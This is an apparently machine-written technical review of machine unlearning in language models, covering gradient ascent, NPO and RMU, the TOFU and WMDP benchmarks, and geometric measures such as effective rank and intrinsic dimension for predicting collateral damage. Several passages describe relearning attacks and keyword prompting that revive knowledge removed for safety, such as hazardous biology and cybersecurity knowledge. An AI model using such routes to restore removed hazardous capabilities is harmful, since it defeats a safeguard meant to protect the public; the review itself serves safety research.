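# Predicting which capabilities resist removal from the geometry of internal representations

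## What does it mean to remove a capability from a model?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses specific knowledge or a specific skill, without retraining it from scratch. Demand for it first came from privacy law. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people request the deletion of their personal data, but deleting a record from a database doesn't remove it from a language model that has already learned to reproduce it. Copyright disputes raised the same problem with books. More recently, researchers have tried to make models unlearn material that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network.

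Developers can remove some knowledge from a model with little effect on the rest. Other knowledge remains after the attempt, returns after a little more training, or is removed only along with neighbouring knowledge. A developer who knew in advance which outcome to expect could skip an expensive run or choose a different safeguard. Several research groups try to predict the outcome from the geometry of the model's internal representations, meaning the shape and position of the activity that a body of knowledge produces inside the network.

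### Representations, forget sets and the ideal result

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for each possible next token. It does this through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used repeatedly in unlearning experiments, has 32. Each layer receives a vector of numbers for each token, combines it with information from earlier tokens, transforms it with the layer's weights, and outputs a new vector. This new vector is the token's representation, or hidden state, at that layer.

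Geometric measures describe the shape of many vectors taken together, including how far they spread, how many directions they use and how much groups of them overlap. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) compared biology with other subjects in Wikipedia. They ran article excerpts through a model, averaged each excerpt's last-layer vectors and scaled the average to length one. This gave one point for each excerpt and a cloud of points for each subject.

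Unlearning starts with a forget set of text, which represents what the model should lose, and a retain set, which represents what it should keep. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, state the usual ideal that the unlearned model should behave like one trained only on the retain set. This ideal doesn't require total ignorance, because a model that has never seen a biology article can still predict most of the ordinary words in one. Wybitul and colleagues therefore stopped each unlearning run shortly after the model's loss (its average prediction error) on biology passed that of a model trained with the biology filtered out. They note that any further rise reflects general degradation rather than the removal of biology.

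They could use that reference because their models had only 254 million parameters. Exact guarantees based on retraining are usually infeasible for larger language models, so researchers rely on benchmark scores instead, as Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) observe in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*.

A stricter definition requires that the information be removed from the model's weights as well as its behaviour. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the example of whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the final weights should not differ predictably between a world where 1948 is right and one where 1949 is. Formally, the mutual information $I(U(\theta);Y)$ between the unlearned weights $U(\theta)$ and the answer $Y$ is zero. A model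 can fail this test without revealing the answer in conversation, because the weights may still contain information that ordinary questions no longer elicit.

### Three methods

Gradient ascent is the oldest of the three methods that recur in this literature. Ordinary training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the probability $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ of the correct text $y$ after a prompt $x$. Gradient ascent runs this backwards on the forget set $D_f$, by minimising

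$$L_{GA}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

This quantity has no lower bound. Zhang and colleagues show in a simple classifier that the gradient from an example does not shrink once the model gets that example wrong. In a language model, they found that general performance quickly fell to zero and the output became gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Most users of gradient ascent therefore add a second term that continues normal training on the retain set, a combination called gradient difference.

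Negative preference optimization (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues designed as a repair, compares the current model with the original one, $\pi_{ref}$:

$$L_{NPO}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

If $r$ is the ratio inside the brackets, the gradient of this loss is the gradient used in gradient ascent multiplied by $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r=1$ and the multiplier is 1, so the two methods begin identically. As an example's probability drops, $r$ and the multiplier fall towards zero, and that example stops contributing to the update. The constant $\beta$ sets how soon this happens, and as $\beta$ approaches zero NPO becomes gradient ascent.

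Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) acts on the hidden states directly. It grew out of work by Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. With $h_\theta(t)$ for the representation of token $t$ at one chosen layer and $h_0(t)$ for its value in the original model, the loss is

$$L_{RMU}=\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\sum_t\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\sum_t\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2 .$$

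Here $u$ is a random vector of length one, drawn once and then fixed, $c$ sets the target's distance from the origin, and $\alpha$ weighs forgetting against retention. The first term pushes the representation of every forget-set token towards the same random target. The second keeps representations of the retain set $D_r$ close to their original values. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why this disrupts answers. Displacing the representation lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical text.

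### The test beds

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduces a dataset of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-and-answer pairs about each. Experimenters first train a model on all 200 and then try to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the starting model knows nothing about these invented authors, training it on only the remaining ones produces the ideal reference and takes little compute.

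WMDP, the benchmark of Li and colleagues, tests hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry with four-choice questions (4,157 in its first version). It is usually paired with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that measures what the model has kept. CounterFact, which Kevin Meng and colleagues built in 2022 for research on editing facts, pairs single true statements with false alternatives. WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, often serves as the retain set and occasionally as the source of the forget set.

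Models learn TOFU's facts in a short extra round of training, whereas they learn WMDP's during the original pretraining. This difference matters because Deeb and Roger found signs that tests on freshly taught facts overestimate how durable unlearning is.

### Three ways to resist removal

A capability can resist removal by surviving the attempt. WMDP measures this by accuracy on the forget questions, where guessing gives 25%. For each forget-set question in TOFU, Maini and colleagues divide the probability of false answers by that of a reworded correct answer. They then compare the ratios from the unlearned model and the reference model with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers plausibly come from the same distribution. The resulting p-value is the "forget quality", and a high value means that the test detects no difference between the two models. When they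 tried to remove only two authors, none of their four baseline methods reached 0.05. A p-value also depends on the number of questions, so forget qualities for 2 authors and for 20 cannot be compared directly.

A model that no longer states a fact may still infer it from related facts, which asking for the fact directly would not detect. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) aims to prevent this indirect recovery.

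A method may also remove a capability only by causing collateral damage, meaning lost performance on anything outside the forget set. The measured damage depends heavily on what is tested. Li and colleagues unlearned biosecurity and cybersecurity with CUT, a forerunner of RMU that steers towards a "novice" direction instead of a random one. On Zephyr-7B, biosecurity accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, while MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The MMLU average hid steep drops in the closely related subjects of virology and computer security. Maini and colleagues designed TOFU to detect such differences by scoring the model separately on fictitious authors outside the forget set, real authors and general world facts. In one run on Llama-2-7B, scores fell sharply on the first group, less on the second and hardly at all on the third.

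A capability can also return after it seems to have been removed. The relearning test checks for this by briefly training the unlearned model and measuring whether the old knowledge comes back. Retraining on the forgotten facts would simply teach them again, so Deeb and Roger choose facts that are no help in guessing one another. They unlearn all of them, retrain on four fifths and test on the remaining fifth. Their recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on that fifth, divided by the accuracy of the original model after the same retraining. Any knowledge that comes back was hidden in the weights. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that emphasizing keywords in the prompt can revive supposedly forgotten knowledge even without further training.

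One experiment shows how far these scores can diverge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) removed WMDP's cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B. They did this once with RMU alone and once with RMU plus CIR, which removes the dominant directions from each weight update.

| Model | Forget accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Forget accuracy after relearning (%) |
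|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.6 | 65.1 | – |
| RMU | 28.7 | 52.8 | 54.6 |
| RMU with CIR | 28.0 | 64.1 | 50.5 |

Both runs nearly succeeded if judged by the first column alone. However, plain RMU lowered the general knowledge score by 12 points and the variant lowered it by one, and most of the removed knowledge came back in both runs. A geometric measure might predict one of these columns and be useless for the others, so claiming that geometry predicts "difficulty" means little without specifying which column.

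### Why runs must forget equally

The two runs in that table are comparable because the models forgot almost the same amount. Every unlearning method has a strength setting, and raising it usually causes both more forgetting and more damage to the rest of the model. In *Where, What, and How to Forget* (Das and Roy, 2026), editing 1% of a model's parameters lowered WMDP accuracy to 41.2% and preserved 96.1% of general performance, while editing 5% lowered accuracy to 38.8% and preserved 91.8%. Someone who compared the 1% setting on one topic with the 5% setting on another could mistake the effect of the setting for evidence that the second topic was more entangled with the rest of the model.

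The cleanest way to compare removal methods is to fix the amount of forgetting and measure the damage to other capabilities. Wybitul and colleagues measure the damage once each model's loss on biology has risen by 0.4. Das and Roy compare their method at 38.9% WMDP accuracy with gradient ascent at 39.8%, and find that their method keeps 95.8% of general performance while gradient ascent keeps 87.4%. Other studies fix the damage and compare the forgetting. Deeb and Roger consider only runs that lose at most 5% of retain accuracy, and *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods* (2024) aligns performance on untargeted data before comparing methods.

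Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, divide one by the other. Their collateral damage ratio is

$$\rho=\frac{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}})}{\log(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}})},$$

where PPL is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts a text, $f$ is the forget set and $e$ is some other set. A value near 0 means selective removal and a value of 1 means that the bystander suffered as much as the target. The ratio is convenient for runs that nobody matched in advance, but it corrects fully for strength only if damage grows in step with forgetting. Gradient ascent's sudden collapses give reason to doubt that.

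Equal forgetting can also be incomplete. The model in Das and Roy's comparison started at 62.1% on WMDP, so at 38.9% it still had more than a third of its original margin over guessing. That remaining third might well be the hardest to remove.

### Facts, topics and skills

The capability to be removed may be a fact, a topic or a skill. A fact is a single retrievable statement, such as a founding date. A topic is a large body of related facts, such as virology. An author in the TOFU benchmark, with 20 linked answers, lies between the two. A skill is the ability to carry out a procedure on inputs the model has never seen, such as writing a Python function. A fact can be written down in full, but no list of examples can cover a skill completely because it applies to new inputs. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, also warn that a model may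 rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge it was supposed to keep.

Few experiments have tried to remove skills. *Reveal and Release* (2025) used programming problems as the forget set and grade-school mathematics as the retain set, and the share of problems solved at the first attempt on a strict coding test fell from 57% to zero. That zero is a little ambiguous, because a program fails its tests whether the model has lost the skill or merely garbles its output. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) cut coding or mathematics performance by more than 80% in most tests, with losses under 10% elsewhere. Their better method does not change the weights. It checks whether a prompt's internal activations fall inside a region typical of the unwanted skill, and if so returns a fixed error message. This is stronger evidence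 that the skill has a recognisable location in activation space than that it can be removed.

Researchers don't consistently distinguish capabilities from knowledge. Das and Roy describe their work as capability unlearning but test it on WMDP's topics. WMDP itself tests both knowledge and skills, which is partly why Deeb and Roger had to filter it. The type of target also affects which method works. Atil and colleagues found that an RMU-style loss reduced toxic language, which is a behaviour rather than knowledge, by only 2–3%, while a loss they designed for the purpose reduced it by 6–24%. A capability may therefore seem hard to remove partly because the method was poorly suited to it.

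### Forecast and diagnosis

A forecast uses only what is available before unlearning: the original model, the forget set and any texts to be protected. Su and colleagues attempt such a forecast by training a regression to predict the damage ratio of an unlearning run before it happens, using features such as the distance between the centres of two sets of texts.

For each direction in representation space, Xiao and colleagues calculate the share of the shift caused by unlearning that a later relearning attack reverses. This calculation requires the model before unlearning, after unlearning and after the attack, so it can explain why knowledge came back, but only once both steps have been run. It may still suggest a way to forecast recovery, because the directions and the variance along them come from the original model.

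Measuring geometry only after unlearning can also mislead. RMU pulls the representations of all forget-set tokens towards one point, so they should cluster more tightly wherever the method works. A tight cluster after unlearning is therefore an effect of RMU, and is little evidence of whether the capability was easy to remove.

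## What do intrinsic dimension, effective rank and variance measure?

Every geometric measure in this literature starts from a cloud of points, like the one Wybitul and colleagues built for each subject. The points are vectors $h_1,\dots,h_n$, one for each text (or each token) at a chosen layer, and in Llama-3.1-8B each vector has 4,096 entries. Effective rank counts the straight directions that the cloud fills, whereas intrinsic dimension counts the coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Most research on how to compute these numbers comes from neuroscience and from studies of ordinary trained models that have not undergone unlearning. Forecasting would also require measuring a model before unlearning.

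### Variance

Write $\bar h$ for the average of the vectors. The covariance matrix is

$$C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (h_i-\bar h)(h_i-\bar h)^\top .$$

Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ form the spectrum. Each is the variance along one principal direction. These directions are perpendicular to one another, and the cloud spreads most along the first. Representational variance is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the trace of $C$ (the sum of its diagonal entries):

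$$V=\operatorname{tr}C=\sum_j\lambda_j=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\lVert h_i-\bar h\rVert^2 .$$

In words, it is the average squared distance from the centre of the cloud.

Doubling every vector multiplies $V$ by four but leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) reports that hidden states grow longer with depth in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, so a raw variance from layer 10 is not comparable with one from layer 20. Wybitul and colleagues avoided this problem by scaling every vector to length one. For such vectors $V=1-\lVert\bar h\rVert^2$, which ranges from 0, when the vectors for all excerpts point the same way, to 1.

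### Counting directions

Two clouds can have the same variance and very different shapes, like a needle and a ball. The rank of $C$ is the number of nonzero eigenvalues, but it is nearly useless on real data because a trace of noise makes every eigenvalue nonzero. Researchers use softer counts instead. The participation ratio is

$$PR=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this measure equals $D$. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that adding one tiny eigenvalue barely changes this measure but increases the rank by one.

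The entropy-based effective rank starts from each direction's share of the variance, $p_j=\lambda_j/\sum_k\lambda_k$, and takes the exponential of the entropy of those shares:

$$\text{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_j p_j\log p_j\Big).$$

A cruder count divides the trace by the largest eigenvalue, which gives $1/p_1$. Only the share of the top direction affects it.

All three formulas come from the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$, $H_\alpha=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_j p_j^\alpha$, which gives more weight to the large eigenvalues as $\alpha$ increases. The exponential of $H_\alpha$ tends to the entropy-based rank as $\alpha$ approaches 1, equals the participation ratio at $\alpha=2$, and tends to trace over largest eigenvalue as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. The Rényi-2 entropy is therefore the logarithm of the participation ratio. Trace over largest eigenvalue is always the lowest of the three counts,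 and the entropy-based rank is always the highest.

Three spectra with a total variance of 4 illustrate this:

| Spectrum | Total variance | Trace over largest eigenvalue | Participation ratio | Entropy-based rank | Rényi-2 entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 1, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | 2 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 1.07 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.39 |

For the middle row, the participation ratio is $16/(4+1+0.25+0.25)=2.91$. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so their entropy is 1.21, and $e^{1.21}$ is about 3.36. The counts agree for the needle and the ball but differ for everything in between, including real spectra.

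RankMe, a popular variant for scoring image models, applies the entropy formula to singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues when the data are centred. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, so the middle spectrum scores 3.83 instead of 3.36. Another common measure is the smallest number of principal directions that together hold a threshold share of the variance. *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues, 2026) proves that a flat spectrum maximises this number for any threshold. The choice of threshold matters a lot, since the middle spectrum needs two directions to reach 75% and all four to reach 90%.

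### Overlap between two clouds

A forget set and a retain set each have their own principal directions. Take the first $k$ from each, as the columns of matrices $U$ and $W$. The singular values of $U^\top W$ are the cosines of the principal angles $\theta_1\le\dots\le\theta_k$. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. A convenient summary is

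$$O=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\cos^2\theta_i=\frac1k\lVert U^\top W\rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 for identical ones. The floor and a wall of a room meet along one line, so their principal angles are 0° and 90° and their overlap is one half.

Two random $k$-dimensional subspaces of a $D$-dimensional space overlap by $k/D$ on average, or about 0.2% for ten directions out of 4,096. Even a 5% overlap would be about twenty times the chance level. If both ten-dimensional subspaces contained one direction common to all text, that direction alone would produce an overlap of 10%.

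Principal angles also don't measure where the clouds are. Two topics can vary along the same directions and still lie far apart, like two parallel sheets of paper. The distance between centres, one of the features in Su and colleagues' regression, measures that separation but not the shared directions. Calling two bodies of knowledge "entangled" could mean that their centres are close or that they vary along the same directions.

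### Intrinsic dimension

All of the counts so far assume straight directions, but a cloud may be curved. *IDEST* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) uses a helix as its example. Each point on the helix has three coordinates, but a single number, the distance along the curve, is enough to locate it. A tightly wound helix whose height is about 2.45 times its radius has nearly equal variance in all three directions, so its participation ratio is close to 3 even though its intrinsic dimension is 1.

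The formal definition rests on how fast a point gains neighbours. If you double a small radius around a point, you enclose about twice as many neighbours on a curve, four times as many on a surface, and $2^d$ times as many on a $d$-dimensional shape. With $\mu(B(x,r))$ for the share of the data within distance $r$ of $x$, the pointwise dimension is

$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\log\mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

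Nobody has infinitely many points, so researchers have to estimate this limit. The most common estimator is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*. It works as follows:

- For each point $i$, find the distance $r_1$ to its nearest neighbour and the distance $r_2$ to its second nearest.
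- Compute the ratio $\mu_i=r_2/r_1$, which is at least 1.
- If the points have roughly constant density out to the second neighbour, the ratios follow the distribution $F(\mu)=1-\mu^{-d}$. The density itself cancels out.
- Sort the ratios to get an empirical version of $F$. Plot $-\log(1-F(\mu_i))$ against $\log\mu_i$ and fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of $d$.

An almost equivalent shortcut is to take one over the average of $\log\mu_i$.

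The distribution in the third step also explains much of the estimator's fragility. Its median ratio is $2^{1/d}$, so in one dimension the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first, but in ten dimensions it is only 7% further, and in fifty dimensions 1.4%. When the two distances are this close, small disturbances to them can change the estimate a great deal.

Facco and colleagues found that a few extreme ratios can ruin the fit. For 2,500 points from a heavy-tailed distribution in 20 dimensions, dropping the largest 10% of the ratios raised the estimated dimension from 6.05 to 22.16. They then adopted this step as standard. It hardly changed their results for a 14-dimensional cube (14.09 before, 13.91 after) or a rolled-up sheet (2.01 both times).

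Two other estimators are used repeatedly. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) of Levina and Bickel extends the same reasoning to $k$ neighbours. The spanning-tree estimator, which Mordacq and colleagues prefer, connects all the points with the shortest possible network of lines and measures how the network's length grows with the number of points. For $n$ points on a $d$-dimensional shape, the length grows like $n^{(d-1)/d}$, so it stays nearly constant on a curve ($d=1$) and grows like $\sqrt n$ on a surface ($d=2$).

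### When the two kinds of dimension disagree

Language models show a gap similar to the one in the toy helix example. In *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024), Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues generated 17-word sentences from a fixed template with 12 slots and 50 possible words for each slot. In one version they filled every slot independently. In others they tied neighbouring slots in groups of two, three or four, which left as few as three free choices per sentence. They also made copies with the words in random order. They ran 10,000 sentences of each kind, in five separate samples, through Pythia models of seven sizes, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The sentences don't test a fact or a skill in the sense used for unlearning.

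For each layer, Lee and colleagues compared intrinsic dimension, estimated with TwoNN, with linear dimension, the number of principal directions that hold 99% of the variance. Intrinsic dimension was on the order of 10 and linear dimension on the order of 1,000. Linear dimension grew in proportion to the model's width, while intrinsic dimension stayed about the same. Both fell when the researchers tied more slots together. Shuffling the words lowered intrinsic dimension but raised linear dimension.

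Lee and colleagues propose that linear dimension tracks the surface variety of the text and intrinsic dimension tracks its meaning. They measured surface variety by each dataset's compressed file size. The rank correlation between compressed size and linear dimension was at least 0.86 in seven of the nine models, but 0.47 in one small Pythia model and −0.50 in another. The correlation between compressed size and intrinsic dimension ranged from −0.36 to 0.05. The evidence that intrinsic dimension tracks meaning is less direct. It relies on the effect of shuffling, and on that effect first appearing around the training step after which the models' language abilities began to rise sharply.

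Mordacq and colleagues found a similar divergence in image models that learn without labels. While one such model, DINO, was training, its intrinsic dimension fell and its RankMe score rose. Across 33 pretrained models, accuracy on a standard image test had a rank correlation of −0.74 with intrinsic dimension and 0.49 with RankMe. They suggest that a good model compresses its inputs onto a simple surface and then spreads that surface over many directions. A large gap between intrinsic dimension and RankMe may also indicate that the surface is strongly curved.

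A sentence such as "this capability is low-dimensional" is therefore incomplete without the formula used to measure dimension, because the same set of texts can have a low dimension under one formula and a high one under another. The linear measure isn't always the larger one. Lee and colleagues found that the participation ratio was smaller than the TwoNN estimate for ordinary text, and set it aside because they took this to contradict theory. But the theory concerns the number of directions needed to contain the whole cloud, and the participation ratio can be far below that number. For example, a flat four-dimensional cloud with variances 97, 1, 1 and 1 has an intrinsic dimension of 4 and a participation ratio of 1.06.

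### Sample size and noise

The participation ratio depends on how many examples the experimenter uses. Chun and colleagues show that when $P$ inputs and $Q$ neurons are random samples from larger populations, the naive estimate follows approximately

$$\frac1{PR_{\text{naive}}}\approx\frac1P+\frac1Q+\frac1{PR_{\text{true}}}.$$

In a language model the experimenter can read every neuron, so the $Q$ term drops out and the remaining bias comes from the limited number of texts. Suppose two sets of text both have a true participation ratio of 100. The estimate would be about 29 from 40 texts and about 98 from 3,960, which are the sizes of the forget and retain sets when an experimenter removes two of TOFU's 200 authors. The forget set would look much simpler than the retain set only because it is smaller. The formula is an approximation for large samples, but small samples clearly give estimates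 that are too low.

Chun and colleagues' correction averages only over products of distinct examples, which removes most of the bias. They tested it on Llama 3 with 483 sentences in each of nine languages. As they cut the number of sentences, the corrected estimate stayed nearly constant while the naive estimate fell. With a tenth of the sentences, the naive estimate still showed roughly which layers had higher dimension but hid finer differences.

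Noise has the opposite effect. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers vectors averaged over several contexts, where estimation error adds a small, roughly equal amount to every eigenvalue. That error varied by a factor of 700 between training runs of the same kind of model. The paper proposes splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the spectrum from the covariance between the two sets of averages, since independent errors cancel on average.

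Formulas for effective rank differ greatly in how much noise affects them, and a long tail of negligible directions can dominate an entropy-based score. For example, if 0.001 is added to every eigenvalue of the spectrum (4, 0, 0, …) in 4,096 dimensions, the trace divided by the largest eigenvalue rises from 1 to 2.0, the participation ratio from 1 to 4.1, and the entropy-based rank from 1 to 134.

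TwoNN has a similar problem. Facco and colleagues sampled points from a flat plane with slight noise in 20 other directions. With a moderate number of points, TwoNN correctly estimated the dimension as 2. The estimate rose when they sampled more points, because nearest neighbours were so close together that the noise determined their distances. They advise repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller subsamples and looking for a range of sizes where the estimate stays level.

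Errors can be larger with small samples. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate*, a 2026 paper, calibrated TwoNN on spheres of known dimension, using 500 noisy points in a 32-dimensional space. The estimates were too high by factors of roughly 2 to 18, with an estimate of 18.7 for a one-dimensional shape. The error exceeded a limit set in advance, so the paper draws no conclusions from its intrinsic-dimension results. For high-dimensional shapes, the estimates are too low, and Schulte and Rügamer show that the underestimate grows drastically as the true dimension rises. An estimator that overestimates low dimensions and underestimates high ones would tend to hide real differences between forget sets.

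### Layers, tokens and dominant directions

The experimenter must also decide which vectors to include. Lee and colleagues used the last token of each sentence, because it is the only one that receives information from the whole sentence. Wybitul and colleagues averaged all the tokens in each excerpt. Averaging cancels much of the variation within a text, and more of it in long texts than in short ones, so a difference in excerpt length can look like a difference in variance.

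A third option is to pool individual tokens. *Less is More* (2025) pooled 60,000 tokens from 7,000 sequences and applied TwoNN separately to each token's 128 nearest neighbours. The estimates varied widely between tokens of the same dataset, so a single estimate for a whole topic is an average over regions with quite different intrinsic dimensions.

Masoomi and colleagues instead built a cloud from the successive tokens of a single answer, in one of the few measurements that concern a skill. On 86 mathematics problems solved by a Qwen2.5 model, the number of principal directions in the cloud separated hard problems from easy ones with a score of 0.90 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This result concerns how hard a problem is to solve, which is different from how hard a skill is to remove. Such comparisons also need to account for answer length, because $n$ tokens can span at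 most $n-1$ directions around their mean.

A single token can distort the whole spectrum. Many models place a special marker at the start of every text, and its vector becomes very large in the middle layers. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied the matrix of all token vectors in a prompt, without subtracting the mean. They prove that if the marker's squared length is $c$ times that of all the other tokens combined, the top direction accounts for at least $c/(1+c)$ of the total squared length. When $c=99$, that share is at least 99%, regardless of the text's content.

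They then tested the cause by removing the component that inflates the marker. In LLaMA3 8B, the entropy of the spectrum stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits, instead of dropping to 0.02 as it normally does. Most of the apparent compression had come from one token with no content. Subtracting the mean across texts removes much of this effect, since the marker's vector is nearly the same in every text. This would not work if each text's average were first scaled to length one, because the marker would already have pulled every average towards the same direction. The simplest precaution is to leave the marker out. The problem is smaller in the final layers, where the vectors' lengths become similar again.

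### Can we trust estimates of intrinsic dimension?

Researchers often check TwoNN against the MLE. Lee and colleagues found nearly identical results, while *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.7 across models, datasets and layers. Agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is correct, because both assume that neighbours are scattered randomly at uniform density and would fail together if they weren't. Mordacq and colleagues show this on a helix with evenly spaced points. Each point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally distant, so the ratio of their distances approaches 1 and TwoNN's estimate goes to infinity. The MLE is also wrong, but the spanning tree method recovers the correct value.

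Estimators built on different principles can reverse a ranking. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (Rao, Rußwurm and colleagues, 2025) examined models that turn a geographical location into a vector. An angle-based estimator gave a dimension of 8.08 for SatCLIP-L40 and 1.70 for CSP-fMoW, while the MLE gave 2.03 and 5.18. The paper also reports that higher dimension went with better performance when measured on the original vectors, but with worse performance when measured on the last hidden layer of a predictor trained on those vectors. The first result used an angle-based estimator and the second used TwoNN, so the change of estimator may also have contributed to the change of sign.

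Papers also use these names inconsistently. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) uses "intrinsic dimensionality" for the participation ratio, which would be near 3 for a helix.

Schulte and Rügamer make the more basic objection that the estimators don't track intrinsic dimension at all, even up to a constant bias. Ordinary network layers are Lipschitz maps, meaning they can stretch distances only by a bounded factor (for attention layers, this requires bounded inputs). Such maps cannot increase intrinsic dimension, yet on 10,000 WikiText prompts, the estimates for all three of their language models rose in the early layers. The estimates rise because near and distant neighbours move apart by similar amounts, which pushes the distance ratios towards 1. They also change from layer to layer in much the same way as the spectrum's entropy,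 so TwoNN may largely be an indirect measure of how evenly variance is spread over linear directions.

I think this objection is a stronger reason to doubt the name "intrinsic dimension" than to doubt the estimates. The theorem concerns infinitely small neighbourhoods, and the intrinsic dimension of a language model's representations is strictly zero, because there are only countably many possible texts. But an estimate made at a finite distance can still describe a real property of the representations. It is also unlikely to be just the entropy of the spectrum, since when Lee and colleagues shuffled the words, their linear and nonlinear measures moved in opposite directions.

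*Less is More* offers some evidence that such estimates depend on what a model has learned. Fine-tuning a RoBERTa model on a set of dialogues lowered the local estimates on unseen dialogues from the same collection by 1.19 standard deviations. On Reddit comments and Wikipedia, the change was 0.1 or less. A low value may therefore mean that the model was trained on similar text, rather than that the text is simple. These explanations are especially hard to separate for memorized text.

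## Why would the geometry of representations affect collateral damage?

Geometry can predict collateral damage only if unlearning harms some retained examples more than others because of where their representations lie. Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, derive such an effect for linear models and then look for it in image classifiers. They measure damage as the difference from a model retrained without the forget set, so they don't count changes that retraining would also have caused.

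### One forget example

A linear model gives each example the score $\theta\cdot x$, where $x$ is a fixed vector of features and $\theta$ is the vector of weights. The last layer of a neural network works like this, with the representation as $x$. Suppose that training has minimised the squared difference between scores and labels, and that a developer then runs gradient ascent on a single example $x_f$ with label $y_f$. Each step changes the weights by

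$$\Delta\theta=2\eta\,(\theta\cdot x_f-y_f)\,x_f ,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The weights only ever move along $x_f$. The score of a retained example $x_q$ therefore changes in proportion to the inner product $\langle x_q,x_f\rangle$, and an example perpendicular to $x_f$ keeps its score however long the run lasts.

The error on the forget example grows by a factor of $1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2$ at every step. Adding up $T$ steps, Dolgova and Stich show that the expected squared error on $x_q$ exceeds the retrained model's by

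$$\langle x_q,x_f\rangle^2\left(\frac{(1+2\eta\lVert x_f\rVert^2)^T-1}{\lVert x_f\rVert^2}\right)^2\sigma^2$$

plus a remainder that shrinks like $1/n$. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels and $n$ is the number of training examples. Retraining contributes almost nothing to the difference, because removing one example out of many barely moves the fitted weights.

For vectors of length one, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them. Damage grows with the square of this cosine, so retained examples with cosines of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 have relative damage of 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81. The squared bracket is the same for every retained example, so it changes the amount of damage but not the ranking. With a step size of 0.01, it grows from 2.9 after 50 steps to 39 after 100, which multiplies every example's damage by about 14. In this model, geometry determines which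 examples suffer most, but the total damage also depends on how much removal training the developer does.

### Many forget examples, and where rank enters

Random labelling is another common baseline for image classifiers. It replaces the forget set's labels with random ones and continues training. Dolgova and Stich analyse it in logistic regression, where the score determines a probability, for a model with at least as many features as examples. With random labelling, every update is a weighted sum of forget vectors, so the weights can move only within the span of the forget set, which is the set of all weighted sums of its vectors.

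Let $Px_q$ be the projection of a retained example onto that span. The rest of $x_q$ is perpendicular to every possible update, so after $T$ steps the score has changed by

$$(Px_q)\cdot(\theta_T-\theta_0).$$

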